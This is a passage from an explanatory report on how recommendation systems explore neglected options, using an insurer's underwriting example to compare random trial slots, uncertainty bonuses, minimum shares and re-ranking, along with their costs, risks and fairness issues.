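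The platform methods above work by trying an option and measuring the response. This can fail when a reward comes only after several good choices in a row. Suppose a broker will start sending large accounts only after ten prompt quotes on small ones. Nine prompt quotes and one delay bring no large accounts, so the system gets no sign that it was close to a reward.

*Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2021) analyses a simple case of this kind, with two possible actions at each step and a reward only for choosing the right one every time. Ordinary Thompson sampling makes a new random draw at every step. Until the system has received a reward, each choice is effectively a coin toss, so the chance of ten right choices in a row is 1 in 1,024. Deep exploration instead draws one complete guess about which actions lead to reward in the long run and follows it until the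 person leaves. If the system knows that one of the two actions is right, it has an even chance of finding the reward on its first attempt.

Zhu, who worked at Meta, and Van Roy tested deep exploration on simulated users. In a simulator based on the shopping site Taobao, it earned an average reward of 16.6 per customer, compared with 9.4 for the best method that explored one step at a time. With new customers, it earned 13.8 compared with 8.8. In a simulator that required lists of recommendations, its lead during training was proportionally smaller, at 147 to 121.

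No live test has confirmed these large gains. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reports a live test on Facebook Reels of one component, a small add-on network that estimates how uncertain the main network's predictions are. The component improved both traffic and engagement efficiency. However, the test used it to approximate ordinary Thompson sampling for new videos, so the results don't show whether sticking to one guess over many steps helps real users. An insurer would also have to stick to a guess about a broker for months, and would complete few such trials a year.

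### The cost of one place in five

The value lost to exploration is easier to calculate for simpler methods. Suppose an insurer's system has dropped class C, the new line, after early bad luck. It now fills all 300 of its monthly places with class A, the familiar property risks, for 45 units of value a month (300 × 0.15). The insurer reserves one place in five for a class drawn at random, so A, B and C each get an average of 20 of the 60 reserved places.

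Clicks fall from 150 to 142 a month and wins from 45 to about 44. If class C is worth 0.32 per showing, total value rises from 45 to 47, because even a random choice among the three classes is better than always showing class A. If class C is worth nothing, total value falls to 40.6. A manager who looked only at clicks and wins would cancel the trial even if it had raised total value.

With 20 class C showings a month, the margin of error on class C's value takes about eight months to shrink to the size of its lead over class A. If class C turns out to be worthless, the trial will have lost about 35 units by then, less than a month's business. If class C is as good as in the example, switching the other 240 places to it would add about 41 units a month, provided brokers send enough applications and the portfolio has room. On these figures, even a modest chance that class C is good justifies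 the trial.

The table compares this method with a minimum-share rule, which gives each class at least 10% of places, and a re-ranking rule, which favours varied lists.

| Method | Class C showings per month | Monthly value if class C is worth 0.32 | Monthly value if class C is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| One place in five at random | 20 | 47 | 40.6 |
| At least 10% for each class | 30 | 48 | 38.4 |
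| Re-ranking for variety | 0 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

**A reserved random place** is the easiest to set up, and it gives every class a known chance of being shown, which the insurer needs to reweight its records later. But it keeps costing money after the system has learned enough. Once class C fills the other places, the reserved fifth lowers monthly value from 96 to 88, so the insurer should shrink it over time. The random draw should also pick a class first and then an application from that class. If class C makes up a tenth of applications and the system draws from all of them, class C gets only six trials a month, and the eight months become more than two years.

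**An uncertainty bonus** loses less over time because it shrinks as results arrive. With the simplest version of the LinUCB formula and α set to 1, a worthless class C would rank above class A for about 44 showings and then no longer be shown. The total loss would be about 6.6 units, instead of 4.4 every month. If class C were good, it would have less than a 3% chance of getting no wins in 44 showings. But the method depends on a sensible estimate of uncertainty. A file can be unusual in ways unrelated to its value, and the system may use its trials on such files. Slow results are also a problem, because the bonus doesn't shrink while quotes are still open.

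**A minimum share per class** guarantees that no class disappears, which suits an insurer with a few well-defined lines. But it keeps showing classes after they have had a fair trial. In the example, the insurer loses about 2 units every month on class B's 30 places and learns almost nothing new. A minimum share also can't protect anything the insurer hasn't defined as a class, such as an unusual kind of contractor.

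Li and colleagues tested a rule of this type that required the updated model to select each racial and ethnic group in proportion to its share of applicants. The estimated hire rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They attribute the fall to the rule's rigidity, because it had to fill each group's places within every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of the batch's quality. The fall seems too large to come from the change in groups alone. Replacing about one selected applicant in six would lower the rate only to about 27%, even if the company hired none of the replacements. The result is therefore evidence of a problem with small batches more than with minimum shares in general.

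**Re-ranking for variety** reorders the best-scoring options so that similar ones don't fill the list. In the table, the system subtracts 0.02 from a file's estimated value for every file of the same class already on the list. It estimates class A at 0.15, class B at 0.08, and class C at 0 after its bad luck. A list of ten then contains seven class A files and three class B files. The list is more varied, but class C is still missing because re-ranking uses the same mistaken estimates.

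Re-ranking can still help when the estimates are roughly right. *DEGR* (2026) reports a seven-day test on the home page of the retailer JD, in which a new re-ranking system raised the click rate by 1.22%, compared with 0.72% without its rule for exploring varied items. This shows that variety can attract clicks within a week, which is a different benefit from learning about neglected options.

For an insurer with a few lines of business, setting aside a small share of recommendations for classes chosen at random seems the best place to start. This needs no estimate of uncertainty, and managers can see exactly what it costs.

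### Experts' time and trust

Underwriters may resent random suggestions. They are experts who already have too many files, and if two of the ten suggestions each morning look foolish, they may stop trusting the other eight. None of the studies above measured this, because they concerned consumers or used old records.

Underwriters probably lose less time than it seems. In the example, they would open about 22 of the 60 reserved files a month, compared with 30 if all 60 were class A. Most unsuitable trials would therefore take only a glance. Trust is harder to protect, and the obvious remedy is to tell underwriters which suggestions are trials and why the insurer is trying them.

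Labeling an option as a trial will also change how often people click on it. If underwriters skip anything marked as a trial, class C will look unpopular because of the label. The insurer can partly avoid this by comparing the value of opened files, which was 1.6 for class C and 0.3 for class A. That comparison could still overstate class C's value if underwriters open only the most promising trials.

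Choosing the right person for each trial would waste less time. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), which describes another Google system, reports that matching each new item to its most suitable audience made exploration more efficient and users more satisfied. Trials with the specialist in the earlier team of five would produce six times as many class C quotes as trials with a colleague, though the specialist's results might be better than the rest of the team could achieve.

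Underwriters could also choose how many trials they see, though those with the narrowest habits may be the first to turn trials off. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested a system with adjustable exploration, using language models instead of real users to judge the lists. The models chose lists without exploration in 52–62% of comparisons when the system had little information about the user, and lists with exploration in 61–73% when it had more. This is weak evidence about people, but it suggests waiting until a new underwriter's list is reasonably good before adding trials.

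### Trials that lose money

In insurance, a bad trial can cost far more than a missed click. The trial above would sell about 19 class C policies in a year. If each one lost 10 units instead of earning 4, the insurer would lose about 190 units, more than four months of the team's usual value. Because claims arrive late, the insurer might sell most of those policies before noticing the losses.

Lending has the same problem. Li and colleagues suggest that exploration could also help with credit scoring and loan approval, but they tested neither. Exploration is riskier in lending than in hiring, because a failed loan can lose most of the money lent, while a failed interview takes only some staff time.

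One reply is that the system only suggests a file, and an underwriter can still refuse it or charge more. That is some protection, though weaker for a new line that nobody on the team knows how to price. Two further limits would help:

- The system should run trials only among applications that the insurer would be willing to accept. The insurer's written rules should decide which those are. If the system's own score decided, it would exclude class C again for the same mistaken reason as before.
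- The insurer should cap the total amount at risk in trials, not only their number. Wang and colleagues include a cap on total cost in their description of the problem. For an insurer, this could mean a maximum sum insured across all trial policies until the first claims results are in.

If the insurer restricts trials to acceptable options, it learns nothing about whether its rules are too strict. That seems a reasonable trade-off when losses are rare and very large.

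### Trials that affect people

When the options are people, giving one person a trial takes that chance from another. Discrimination law limits how a firm may run such trials. Li and colleagues explain that US regulators check whether people are treated differently because of characteristics such as race or sex, and whether success rates differ greatly between groups. European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination.

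These two requirements can conflict. The exploration-bonus model used race, ethnicity and sex among its inputs, so it could give applicants a larger bonus for belonging to a group that was rare in the data. The 2021 version describes this kind of input as a legal grey area. But the updated model, which had no bonus, cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, which could raise concerns about unequal outcomes.

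Li and colleagues therefore also tested the bonus model without those inputs. The Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 10%, and the hire rate fell only slightly. The Asian share rose most, from 43% to 63%, because the model now gave Asian applicants larger bonuses for their varied education and work histories. The White share fell from 33% to 23%. Removing the inputs didn't make the model neutral between groups, and the model still used details such as location, which can be related to race.

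An exploration bonus does not ensure fairness, because the advantage it gives shrinks as results come in. When Li and colleagues simulated a fall in the hire rate of a minority group, the model with the bonus selected far fewer people from that group. A firm that wants or needs to protect a group's access has to check that group's outcomes directly, and take legal advice before it builds group membership into the trials.
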